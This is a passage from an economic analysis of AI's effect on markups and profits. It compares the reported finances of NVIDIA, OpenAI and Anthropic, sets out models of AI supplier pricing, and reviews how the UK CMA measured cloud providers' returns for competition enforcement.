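| Replaces labor and keeps the saving | 100 | Unchanged | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Replaces labor and keeps its old markup | 88.9 | Higher | 25 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Uses AI only to set prices | 104 | Unchanged | 45 | 1 | 13 |

The study would also need a fair comparison group. An AI supplier could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms, so that adopters would not already be better managed or faster growing. Researchers would have to avoid comparing adopters with their direct competitors. If an adopter's sales rose 10 percent and its competitor's fell 10 percent as a result, the comparison would show a gain of 20 percent. Researchers would need to follow prices long enough for competitors to copy the technology.

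Small firms' AI spending may still be too low for such a study to detect an effect. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm had revenue of $46 million, and median planned AI investment for 2026 was $35,000. A firm at both medians would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on AI. Even if it saved $10 for every dollar spent and kept all the savings, its margin would rise by less than 1 percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error on Rice and Guerrini's estimate of the margin after ChatGPT's release.

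## What the accounts of companies that sell AI show

Most companies that use AI still spend too little on it for the effect to show clearly in their margins. Their payments go to a few suppliers whose business is mostly or entirely AI, so any profit from AI should be easier to see in those suppliers' accounts. It is still unclear whether the suppliers earn pure profit and, if they do, whether it comes from market power, a better product or past investment.

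### Three suppliers compared

NVIDIA designs chips for training and running AI models. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Its cost of revenue was therefore about $29.2 billion, a quarter of what customers paid. After operating expenses of $9.2 billion, it had an operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue. (Net income was $65.3 billion, but that figure also reflects taxes and any gains or losses on investments.)

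OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its cost of revenue was $3.5 billion, and it spent another $8.6 billion on R&D.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company's computing bill was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

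| Billions of dollars | NVIDIA, quarter to October 2026 | OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 5.7 | 16.3 |
| Cost of supplying customers | 29.2 | 3.5 | at most 3.0 (computing only) |
| Revenue divided by that cost | 4.0 | 1.63 | at least 5.4 |
| Cost of developing products | 9.2 (all operating expenses) | 8.6 | at least 6.0 (computing only) |
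| Revenue divided by both costs | 3.0 | 0.47 | 1.8 |

The Anthropic column makes the company look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out researchers' pay, customer support and anything Anthropic pays the cloud companies that sell Claude. If the only cost counted were the computing that serves customers, its margin would be at least 82 percent. PitchBook (2026), written before the filing, used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. Much of the gap could come from the two calculations counting different shares of the computing bill as a cost of sales.

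OpenAI's ratio of 1.63 is close to the average markup of 1.61 that De Loecker and colleagues estimated for listed companies, yet its R&D and cost of revenue together exceeded its revenue by $6.4 billion. Its average cost was about 3.5 times its cost of supplying customers. The identity that links markups to profit implies that a company with returns to scale that large could charge a much higher markup and still lose money.

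About nine-tenths of Anthropic's net loss for the half-year, which was about $80.7 billion, came from convertible notes and similar contracts, so the loss is almost no guide to how its business performed. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that these are loans that will turn into shares. When the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed the lenders became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

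Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent, which excludes the cost of shares given to employees and some other items. An economist would count the cost of the shares, since they dilute the other owners' stakes just as cash pay would reduce their profit. With all the excluded items counted, the company made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion.

### Whether past research explains NVIDIA's profit

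Part of NVIDIA's margin might be a return on research that it expensed years ago. A generous test assumes that all its operating expenses are investment, that the resulting asset loses 30 percent of its value a year, and that investors require a 10 percent return. Each dollar of the asset then costs 40 cents a year. Operating income is running at $310 billion a year, so the asset would have to be worth $775 billion to account for all of it. That is 21 years of operating expenses at the current rate, even before subtracting depreciation. NVIDIA's operating expenses also grew by 57 percent over the year, and capitalizing spending that grows faster than the required return raises measured profit.

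Some of NVIDIA's profit may reward investors for the risk that another company's chips would win, since the winner's accounts don't include what the losing companies spent. Even so, NVIDIA almost certainly earns a large pure profit. It is harder to tell how much of that profit comes from having a better product.

Suppose a data center can do a job with rival chips for $100, and the rival earns no profit at that price. If NVIDIA can supply chips that do the same job at a cost of $25, it can charge just under $100. Its price is then nearly 4 times its cost, and its customers are no worse off than if NVIDIA did not exist. The same markup could instead arise because customers have written their software for NVIDIA's chips and would find it costly to switch. Both explanations fit the gross margin equally well.

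Scarcity could also explain part of NVIDIA's margin. If the company cannot get more chips made this quarter, each chip it sells to one customer is unavailable to another, and the price can rise far above the accounting cost until supply catches up. A markup based on scarcity should then shrink. NVIDIA's gross margin instead rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent while its revenue doubled, though demand may have grown as fast as supply. Some large buyers are turning to other suppliers. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases worth $161 billion with Broadcom, and Sacra's *Anthropic* describes an agreement to lease Google's chips through the same company. If NVIDIA's margin falls once such chips are in wide use, much of it came from a temporary lead.

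### How long a trained model earns money

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are profitable depends mostly on how one treats the cost of training. If a company could train a model once and sell it for many years, training would be a one-time expense and the yearly surplus after it would be profit. If the model loses its value within a year or two, training is an investment that depreciates quickly. If customers leave as soon as a rival has something better, the company has to keep training new models to keep them, and training is a recurring expense, like rent.

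The table applies each treatment to Anthropic's first half of 2026. It assumes that exactly a third of computing spending went to serving customers and the remaining $6.0 billion went to R&D. All other operating costs, such as pay, came to about $8.0 billion.

| Treatment of the $6.0 billion | Cost charged to the half-year | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time expense that need not recur | 0 | 5.3 | 32% |
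| Investment that loses half its value in 12 months | 2.2 | 3.1 | 19% |
| Investment that loses half its value in 6 months | 3.1 | 2.2 | 13% |
| Running cost | 6.0 | −0.7 | −4% |

*Billions of dollars, except the last column.*

The rates of decline in the two middle rows are illustrative. Both rows assume a 10 percent required return and research computing that has long grown as fast as Anthropic's whole computing bill, which was 4.3 times as large in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier. Most of the spending is therefore recent, so the stock of older models that must earn the required return is small. If the spending stopped growing and revenue stayed the same, annual depreciation would rise to match the spending. The charge would rise to between $6.4 billion and $6.8 billion, and the profit would become a loss of more than $1 billion.

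The limited evidence on how fast models lose value points toward the bottom of the table. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) attributes much of this to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practice. If that is right, customers respond to a rival's better model within months. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate its own research, in which case it can hardly treat training as finished.

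OpenAI's case is starker, because its first-quarter revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $2.2 billion, and it would need almost four quarters like that to recover one quarter's R&D, before paying for sales, administration or any return to investors. Models that lose half their value in a year could not earn back their R&D without strong revenue growth. Such growth is possible, since Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent in a single quarter, but OpenAI is still betting on future profit, and its current accounts show no pure profit yet.

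### Paying for computing before anyone uses it

The cost of one more unit of AI service also depends on how much computing capacity is idle. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline that leases planes. An extra passenger costs the airline almost nothing until the plane is full, and then the airline needs another plane. An AI company's marginal cost can swing in the same way, so its markup can change even when its power over customers has not.

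In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent to $17.0 billion, but its computing costs rose by 77 percent, so the ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. About $5 billion of the computing costs was for short-term capacity, which was much more expensive than capacity under its long-term contracts. The higher computing costs, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

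A company that has run out of contracted capacity pays the short-term price for its next unit, so its marginal cost is higher than its average cost. The ratio of at least 5.4 in the first table uses average cost, so it probably overstates the true markup. A company short of chips also gives up training its next model on any chip it uses to serve customers. The accounts record the rent on the chip but not the value of the forgone training.

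Anthropic has agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including about $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, according to Sacra, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time. If demand disappoints, Anthropic would still have to pay for the capacity and might cut prices until they barely covered electricity. If demand exceeds the contracted capacity, companies that bought capacity early will earn high margins because they guessed right.

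Anthropic's move into leasing equipment will also change its accounts. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It will now treat much of the new equipment more like an investment and spread the cost over time. An analyst who compares its margins before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new accounting for a change in the business.

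### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Some of the companies that sell computing to AI developers also invest in them. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round raised $65 billion, including $15 billion from large cloud companies, of which $5 billion came from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 million in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's computing. Supplying that computing costs $6 million. The cloud company reports a profit of $4 million and owns a stake that it values at $10 million. If the stake turns out to be worth $5 million, the cloud company has lost $1 million overall. Until the stake's worth is known, the company's computing margin depends on a guess about the developer's future.

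Sacra describes Google as an investor in Anthropic, one of its largest suppliers of computing and a competitor with its own Gemini models. Google also sells Claude through its cloud marketplace. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing omits what Anthropic pays each of them. If one of these companies charged less for computing and kept more of each marketplace sale, profit would move from one line of its accounts to another and Anthropic's margin over computing would rise, even though nothing had changed for the people who use Claude.

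Each company in this chain can add a markup. By the figures above, Anthropic spends at most $18 on computing to serve each $100 of sales. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, so about $14 of the $18 might pay for equipment. If the equipment maker earned NVIDIA's gross margin, it spent less than $4 supplying that equipment. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and the cloud company adds its own margin. Still, it suggests that most of the price of an AI service pays for research and other work or becomes profit, rather than covering the cost of making equipment.

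### The workers are on someone else's payroll

Economists can't tell from these accounts, however carefully they adjust them, whether the money came from replacing labor. Suppose three customers each pay an AI supplier $10 million. One, the example firm, lays off staff who together earned $20 million. Another uses the service to write advertisements it would never have paid a person to write. The third sells a product that could not exist without AI. The supplier records revenue of $30 million, and would record the same if all three had replaced workers or none had.

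A supplier's payroll does not show whether its customers replaced workers with AI. A chip designer with few employees and enormous revenue has a very low labor share, which can pull down the national figure even if software replaced none of its staff. If the example firm keeps its price at 100, its workers receive 25 of its income of 63, or 40 percent. If the AI supplier pays 2 of the 10 it receives in wages and buys nothing from other firms, workers at the two companies together get 27 of a joint income of 73, or 37 percent. Before adoption, the share was 62 percent. Each company's accounts show part of this fall, but only the adopter's payroll records show what caused it.

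### How much of the saving a monopolist would keep

Economic models can at least set out what to expect if an AI supplier did have market power. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, consider a company with a monopoly on an AI that replicates a human skill perfectly. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses.) They start from the usual rule for a profit-maximizing seller, here with a factor $\mathcal{M}$ added:

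$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{\mathcal{M}}{\varepsilon}.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which sales of the AI fall when its price rises by one percent. A company that cares only about profit has $\mathcal{M}=1$.

Suppose people do a task for 100 and the AI can do it for 50. Lehr and Restrepo assume that customers buy 3 percent more of the work when its price falls by 1 percent. At first the AI company also competes with the people who still do the work, so the elasticity of demand it faces, $\varepsilon$, is about 4.2 and it charges about 66, a markup of 1.32. Workers then leave the occupation at 4 percent a year. As the company loses its only competition, $\varepsilon$ falls toward 3 and the price rises toward 75, a markup of 1.5.

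The supplier's share of the saving on each task is

$$\text{supplier's share}=\frac{P-MC}{w-MC},$$

where $w$ is what people charged before the AI arrived. In the example it is 32 percent at first and 50 percent in the long run. The rest goes to consumers, because the firms that buy the AI are perfectly competitive in this model and keep nothing. If the AI could do the task for 20, the rule gives a price of about 30 at first. The markup would be higher, at 1.48, but the supplier's share would be only about 12 percent. A monopolist gives up most of the saving here because lower prices bring in so much more work.

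A company might also hold its price down on purpose. Lehr and Restrepo lower $\mathcal{M}$ for a supplier that values benefits to the whole economy, and raise it in the early years for one that wants to limit disruption to workers. In their example, the markup is about 1.15 at first and 1.2 later for a supplier that would give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy. Anthropic's charter requires it to weigh a public benefit against its shareholders' interests, so a low markup at Anthropic would not prove that it faces strong competition.

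Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, reach a much less generous result. Their supplier is a foreign monopolist that charges each firm a fee per unit of output, $p_X$, and a fixed fee for access, $\phi$. Firms either adopt AI completely or not at all. They adopt only if

$$p_X \le m_0\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}-c,$$

where $m_0$ is what a unit would cost to make without AI, $c$ is an adopter's remaining labor cost per unit, $F$ is the firm's other fixed cost, and $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between firms.

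With $m_0=80$, $c=55$, $\sigma=5$ and no access fee, the supplier can charge up to 25 per unit, which takes the whole saving. If a regulator capped the usage fee at 15, the supplier could add an access fee equal to 71 percent of each firm's other fixed costs before any firm stopped using AI. Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges as much as it can without deterring adoption, and that capping one fee leads it to take more profit through the other.

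An adopter's accounts would look ordinary, as they did when the example firm's supplier had no rivals. Its markup is 1.25 with or without AI, and new firms enter until pure profit is zero.

The two models differ mainly in how customers respond to price. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, households spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's products, so the supplier loses little revenue by raising its fee until firms abandon AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a supplier that charges a high price loses a lot of work. Neither model includes a rival AI supplier. Real customers can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, or run one of the cheaper Chinese models themselves. Sacra cites a report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

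Anthropic's ratio of at least 5.4 is hard to fit to either picture. Under the usual pricing rule, it would mean that a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by at most about 1.2 percent, which seems implausible for a company whose customers can leave at any time. The ratio is probably this high because it leaves out much of the cost of serving one more customer, including scarce capacity and the fees paid to cloud companies.

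### Prices and usage that would reveal the supplier's share

The formula for the supplier's share requires the price a customer pays for a piece of work, the supplier's cost of doing it, and what the customer used to pay people for it. Of these, public data give only partial information about the price. AI companies bill most usage by the *token*, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Sacra gives Anthropic's list prices per million tokens as $10 for input and $50 for output on Fable 5.1, and $2 and $10 on the smaller Sonnet 5.5. But large customers may negotiate discounts, and the filing doesn't report how many tokens Anthropic sold or its revenue and cost per token.

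Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require those figures, as it already requires oil and gas companies to report production, average price and average cost per barrel. They also want companies to disclose how much of their contracted capacity is in use, which would help distinguish the effect of a high markup from that of a full data center. Tokens are less uniform than barrels, though, because a better model may need fewer of them for the same job. The price of a completed task, such as one reviewed contract, would be a better measure.

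Token volumes would also show how customers respond to price. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but without volumes, outsiders can't tell how much the cuts increased usage. If a supplier offered discounts to randomly chosen customers, an economist could estimate $\varepsilon$ directly from the change in their usage and compare the markup it implies with the one in the accounts.

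The rest of the evidence has to come from customers' payroll records, which show what they paid for the same tasks before they bought AI. The example firm pays 10 for a service that replaces 20 in wages. If serving it costs the supplier 1.8, in line with Anthropic's computing costs, the supplier keeps 8.2 of a total saving of 18.2, or 45 percent. If the supplier's cost rises to 5 once a fair charge for training and other costs is included, its share falls to 33 percent. If training is a running cost and the supplier only breaks even, its share is zero, and the firm and its customers get all the gain.

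## What competition authorities can use

A competition authority can bring a case against an AI company without knowing how much of its customers' wage savings the company keeps. In a US monopolization case, the government must show that a firm has monopoly power in a defined market (a group of products that customers regard as substitutes). It must also show that the firm got or kept that power by some means other than offering a better product. EU law similarly requires proof that a firm has a dominant position and has abused it. To stop a merger, an authority must show that the merger would probably weaken competition. The UK also has market investigations, which let the authority act when features of a market harm competition, even if no company has broken a rule.

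The example firm's price of 100 and cost of 80 could reflect captive customers or only a temporary lead, and the margin alone does not show which. The US Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging a monopoly price is not by itself unlawful, partly because the hope of doing so encourages firms to innovate. EU law does allow cases against excessive prices, but since the *United Brands* judgment of 1978, an authority has had to show that the price is unfair as well as far above cost. Authorities have mostly brought these cases over old medicines, whose prices can jump while their costs stay the same.

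### Why economists stopped treating profit as proof of monopoly

Economists once treated high profits as stronger evidence of market power. In 1951 Joe Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries and found that firms earned more on their capital in industries where the eight largest made over 70 percent of sales. Other economists found similar patterns, and in 1968 a White House task force proposed a law to break up concentrated industries.

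Harold Demsetz attributed high profits in concentrated industries to efficiency, based on which firms earned them. If a few large firms were keeping an industry's price high, its small firms would benefit from that price too. In Demsetz's 1973 data, large firms in concentrated industries earned more, but small ones did not. Lower costs at large firms explain this better than collusion does.

In 1983 Franklin Fisher and John McGowan showed that a company's accounting return, its profit divided by the book value of its assets, can differ greatly from the return its investments actually earn. Fisher had been IBM's chief economic witness in a long monopolization case in which the government pointed to IBM's profits.

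Suppose two types of machine each cost 100, last two years and earn 10 percent a year. The first brings in 11 in the first year and 108.9 in the second. The other brings in 77 and then 36.3. Accountants write off 50 a year for both. The table shows the accounting return of a company that buys the same type every year.

| Growth of yearly spending on machines | Machines that earn late | Machines that earn early |
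|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 13.4% |

The true return is 10 percent throughout. AI servers probably earn more in their early years, because newer chips soon make them less valuable. A fast-growing AI company could therefore look more profitable than it is.

The accounts are wrong because they value every year-old machine at 50. After a year, the late earner is worth 99 and the early earner 33. With those values, the accounting return is 10 percent in all six cases. Jeremy Edwards, John Kay and Colin Mayer argued in 1987 that profit rates can be informative if economists value the assets properly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites their book in support of its own method, which it explains in *Appendix E* to its cloud services report.

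### What each kind of evidence requires

An authority can compare a firm's yearly *return on capital* with the return investors require. Before adopting AI, the example firm had an operating profit of 22 on assets of 120, a return of 18 percent. If it rents the AI and keeps its price at 100, its return rises to 27 percent, while investors require 10 percent. The authority can calculate this without knowing whether the firm replaced any workers, but the calculation does not show why the return is high. If the return stays above what investors require for many years, the authority has a reason to ask why competition has not reduced it.

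*Price-cost tests* are used to identify prices that are too low. Under the EU's *AKZO* judgment of 1991, a dominant firm that charges less than its average variable cost is presumed to be breaking the law. If its price is between average variable cost and average total cost, the authority must show that the firm planned to eliminate a competitor. In the United States, the government must also show that the firm could later recover its losses. Even if the example firm were dominant, it could charge 85 once AI had cut its cost to 80, although a rival with a cost of 90 would lose money at that price. The authority needs to know the firm's cost but not the reason for it. For AI developers, the hard part is deciding whether training is a variable cost, since OpenAI's revenue covered its cost of supplying customers but not its research.

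*Merger analysis* uses margins directly. When one merging firm raises its price, some of the customers it loses go to its partner, and the merged company keeps the profit on them. Economists often make a first estimate of the incentive to raise prices by multiplying the share of lost customers who would go to the partner by the partner's margin over marginal cost. If 30 percent would go to the example firm, whose margin rises from 10 to 20 percent when it adopts AI, the estimate rises from 3 to 6 percent. A merger with this firm is therefore more worrying after it has replaced workers, even if its rivals compete as hard as before. Economists can refine the estimate by simulating the merger with a model of customer demand, which either takes the same margin as an input or infers it from buyers' behavior.

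The source of a saving matters when merging companies say that the merger will cut their labor costs. US and EU authorities give credit only for savings that the companies could not achieve separately and that would benefit customers enough to prevent harm. Labor savings from an AI subscription that a company could buy without merging therefore get no credit.

*Pass-through* evidence shows how prices responded to a change in cost, so the authority must know how large the labor saving was. High pass-through does not rule out market power. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a cost cut, and competing firms that all receive the same cut pass on all of it, but a firm that keeps a constant markup passes on more than all of it, as the example firm did at a price of 88.9. A cost cut that only one firm receives is a poor test because its rivals' costs may still set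 the price. A better test is a change that affects all competitors, such as a lower price from a shared AI supplier.

Documents and contracts can show what a company did to its rivals, and an authority can use them for this without knowing the source of the company's profit. A contract that bars customers from using a competitor may be evidence of harm to competition, while a plan to replace 500 clerks with software is not, however much it raises profit.

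### How the CMA measured cloud profits

The most detailed recent test of these methods is the CMA's investigation of cloud services, the computing power, storage and software tools that companies rent over the internet. It followed the 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* from the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, which raised concerns about customers locked in to one provider and the high profits of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing infrastructure, and Google had 5 to 10 percent.

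The CMA does not usually treat margins alone as a suitable test of excess profit if it can measure the return on capital. For each cloud business, it calculated capital as the value of the assets the business used, minus what the business owed suppliers and the value of services customers had paid for but not yet received. It divided operating profit by this capital and compared the result with an estimate of the return that investors in large cloud companies would require.

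1. It put the long-run return on shares at 6.2 to 7.5 percent a year after inflation.
2. It adjusted this for how strongly cloud companies' shares move with the market, which gave 6.2 to 8.1 percent.
3. It added inflation of 2.0 to 2.7 percent.
4. It divided by one minus a tax rate of 15 to 20 percent, because operating profit is a figure before tax.

The result was 9.8 to 13.9 percent, which the CMA rounded to 10 to 14. AWS earned more than that every year.

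| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Return on total assets | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Return after subtracting estimated short-term debts | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |

Between 2023 and 2024, AWS's margin rose by 10 percentage points but its return on total assets rose by only 3, because its assets grew much faster than its sales. Looking only at the margin would suggest a far bigger change in the business. Microsoft's division that includes Azure earned more than 45 percent every year from 2018 to 2024. The CMA had to estimate profit for Azure alone, and on that estimate Azure earned more than 20 percent in each of the last three years.

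### Which assets count

Microsoft and AWS both argued that the CMA had understated their capital or overstated their profit. Microsoft pointed out that both companies had lengthened the period over which they write off equipment, which raises reported profit. The CMA replied that a longer period also leaves more capital on the books.

Writing servers off over more years can raise a company's operating margin without changing its return on capital. Suppose a company's spending on servers has long grown by 30 percent a year, and its accounts show a 30 percent return when it writes servers off over four years. If it had always used six years, its yearly profit and its capital would both be 22 percent higher, so the return would still be 30 percent. Its operating margin would also be 22 percent higher, for example 37 percent instead of 30. The return stays exactly the same only when it equals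 the growth rate. In the year a company switches to the longer period, profit rises before capital does, so the return rises at first.

Microsoft also wanted the CMA to count the full historical cost of building Azure, including equipment it had already written off. The CMA refused because that equipment had also earned returns in earlier years, which the calculation left out. AWS asked the CMA to count cash and marketable securities as capital, and the CMA answered that these are a way of funding a business rather than operating assets.

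The main dispute was over intangible assets. The CMA counts one only if the company spent money mainly to earn future income, the spending was on top of the normal costs of running the business, and the asset can be identified separately from the business as a whole. AWS said it was not credible to assume that it had no relevant intangibles, and proposed estimates for its goodwill and brand. The CMA rejected both, saying that AWS had given no evidence of spending on a separate brand asset, and that counting goodwill risked treating excess profit as capital. It did count the technology and customer relationships that Microsoft acquired with GitHub and Nuance. Adding estimates for other acquisitions changed AWS's return by less than 0.1 percentage points and that of Microsoft's larger division by less than 1.5.

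These criteria exclude much of what Crouzet and Eberly would count, such as the cost of building a better organization. Still, unrecorded assets would have to be very large to explain AWS's profit. In 2024 AWS earned $40 billion on total assets of about $154 billion. If its unrecorded investment had stopped growing, it would take about $130 billion of unrecorded assets to bring the return down to 14 percent. If that investment were growing by 7 percent a year, it would take about $260 billion. If it were growing by 14 percent or more, no amount would be enough, because unrecorded investment inflates profit only when it grows more slowly than the required return.

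AI does not seem to explain Microsoft's high returns either. The CMA concluded from the company's forecasts that Azure's gross margin would have been higher without AI services, and it expected the same of the return on capital.

### What the CMA concluded

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that high concentration and barriers to entry had given AWS and Microsoft market power in cloud services, and it treated their returns as only one sign of that power. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider each year, partly because providers charge *egress fees* for moving data out and because their services work differently from one another.

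The third problem was Microsoft's software licensing. For some products, Microsoft charged AWS and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. The rivals passed on at least part of this cost, and many customers used the software on Azure instead. The CMA estimated that AWS and Google earned low margins on services that include Microsoft software, which it found consistent with Microsoft partly shutting them out. But it added that profit margins are "not determinative of foreclosure". Low margins at Microsoft's rivals can be as informative as high margins at Microsoft.

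AWS answered that its share had fallen substantially since it launched in 2006, that its rivals were growing faster and that less than 15 percent of IT spending went to cloud services. Charles River Associates' *Economic response to the CMA's Competitive Landscape Working Paper* (2024), written for AWS, argued that large providers gained only limited savings from their size. Microsoft said the CMA had misjudged how AI was driving competition. Google, which competes with both, said the profitability results reinforced the findings, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA urged to expedite proposed targeted interventions against AWS and Microsoft*.

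AWS's falling share is weak evidence of tough competition, because AWS started as the only provider and Microsoft gained much of the share AWS lost. None of the companies needed to argue about labor substitution. A cloud provider may well save its customers the cost of their own technicians, but that would not explain why they find it hard to leave.

### What followed in 2026

The investigation ended with a recommendation that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft *strategic market status*, which would allow it to set binding rules for them. In March 2026 the board decided against investigating their cloud businesses for now. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together,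 and to connect their data centers directly. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so in May it opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software.

Tech Policy Press calls the commitments non-binding in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*, although the companies promised to write the fee changes into customers' contracts. The law firm Macfarlanes asks in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* whether the authority is underusing its new powers.

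On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026), and it must decide by 13 February 2027. The same day, it said that AWS and Microsoft could both do more to help customers switch clouds or use several (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November it asked developers for evidence on two technical obstacles, access controls and the software that runs applications across machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

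None of these measures limits profit. If customers start to switch and the companies' returns fall toward 14 percent, that will suggest the old barriers supported part of the profit. Heavy spending on AI servers could also lower returns, so the CMA would need to watch prices and switching as well.

### Inquiries into AI companies elsewhere

Margins play little part in the published AI inquiries. The European Commission has been assessing whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as *gatekeepers* in cloud services, a status that carries special obligations. The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if its revenue or market value and its number of users pass certain thresholds, regardless of its profit. The CMA also lists a Brazilian investigation of Microsoft's conduct in corporate software and cloud computing, and a Japanese one into whether Microsoft restricts customers from combining Azure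 with other providers' services. In December 2025 the Commission opened a case on whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

An investigator could use NVIDIA's gross margin of about 75 percent as evidence that the company is dominant, but the inquiries described here concern merger terms, switching between suppliers and the treatment of customers rather than profit alone. China's market regulator announced in September 2025 its preliminary view that NVIDIA had broken the conditions under which it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. France's competition authority warned in 2024 that AI developers depended heavily on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. Press reports that year described a US Justice Department inquiry into whether NVIDIA penalized customers who also bought from rivals.

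US authorities have looked at conduct too. A Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It described contracts that required AI developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The department alleged that landlords were sharing private data through the software and using its recommendations to avoid competing on rent. That conduct would raise margins, but the government would still have to prove that it took place.

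### Whether rising markups justify stronger enforcement

Some economists think the rise in markups is reason enough to enforce competition law more strictly. Thomas Philippon argued in *The Great Reversal* (2019) that many US markets had become less competitive than European ones because American authorities had grown lax and companies lobbied to protect themselves. The Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* makes a similar case for faster action on cloud services. Enforcement may come too late if a company's temporary lead has already become permanent.

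The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that usually argues for restraint in antitrust, argued in its response to the CMA that concentration is a poor guide to harm and that high profits are compatible with competition in a *contestable* market, one that rivals could easily enter if prices rose. It also holds that the evidence does not support claims of durable monopoly in AI.

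The argument that the market is contestable is stronger for AI models than for cloud services. Anthropic's growth slowed within months when its models compared less well with rivals', and its customers could leave at any time. The cloud market is hard to see as contestable, because customers almost never switch, entrants must spend heavily on data centers they cannot easily resell, and AWS's return has exceeded 20 percent every year since 2016.

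Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton explain in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (2019) why neither side can settle the question with national averages. They reject studies that compare profits with concentration across industries, because profits and concentration both depend on costs, demand and the way firms compete. They think estimates from production data have helped to measure broad trends, but industries differ too much for a trend to identify a cause. In some industries, firms spent more on fixed costs to lower their marginal costs, while in others mergers raised prices. Economists therefore need to estimate demand, marginal cost and fixed cost separately for each industry. They also argue that some kinds of enforcement deserve more attention regardless of why markups rose.

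The CMA's study of cloud services examines profits and switching but does not measure the harm to customers. The CMA says that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent above the competitive level. The 5 percent is an illustration, and a better figure would require an estimate of customer demand.

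## What a targeted tax would need to measure

A competition authority can act against a restrictive contract without putting a figure on the profit the contract protects, but a tax office must be able to calculate that figure for every taxpayer. Gordon and Patel complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that US lawmakers were arguing over which AI tax to adopt before saying what it should achieve.

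*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) groups the tax options by who pays. Grouping them by what the government has to measure shows which ones depend on the dispute over the source of profits. A tax on above-normal returns requires the government to measure each firm's pure profit but not to identify its source. A tax on automation requires it to measure how much labor AI replaced, or a proxy such as AI use. The government has to divide profit between labor substitution and market power only if the tax depends on the profit's source.

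### Taxing profit above the normal return

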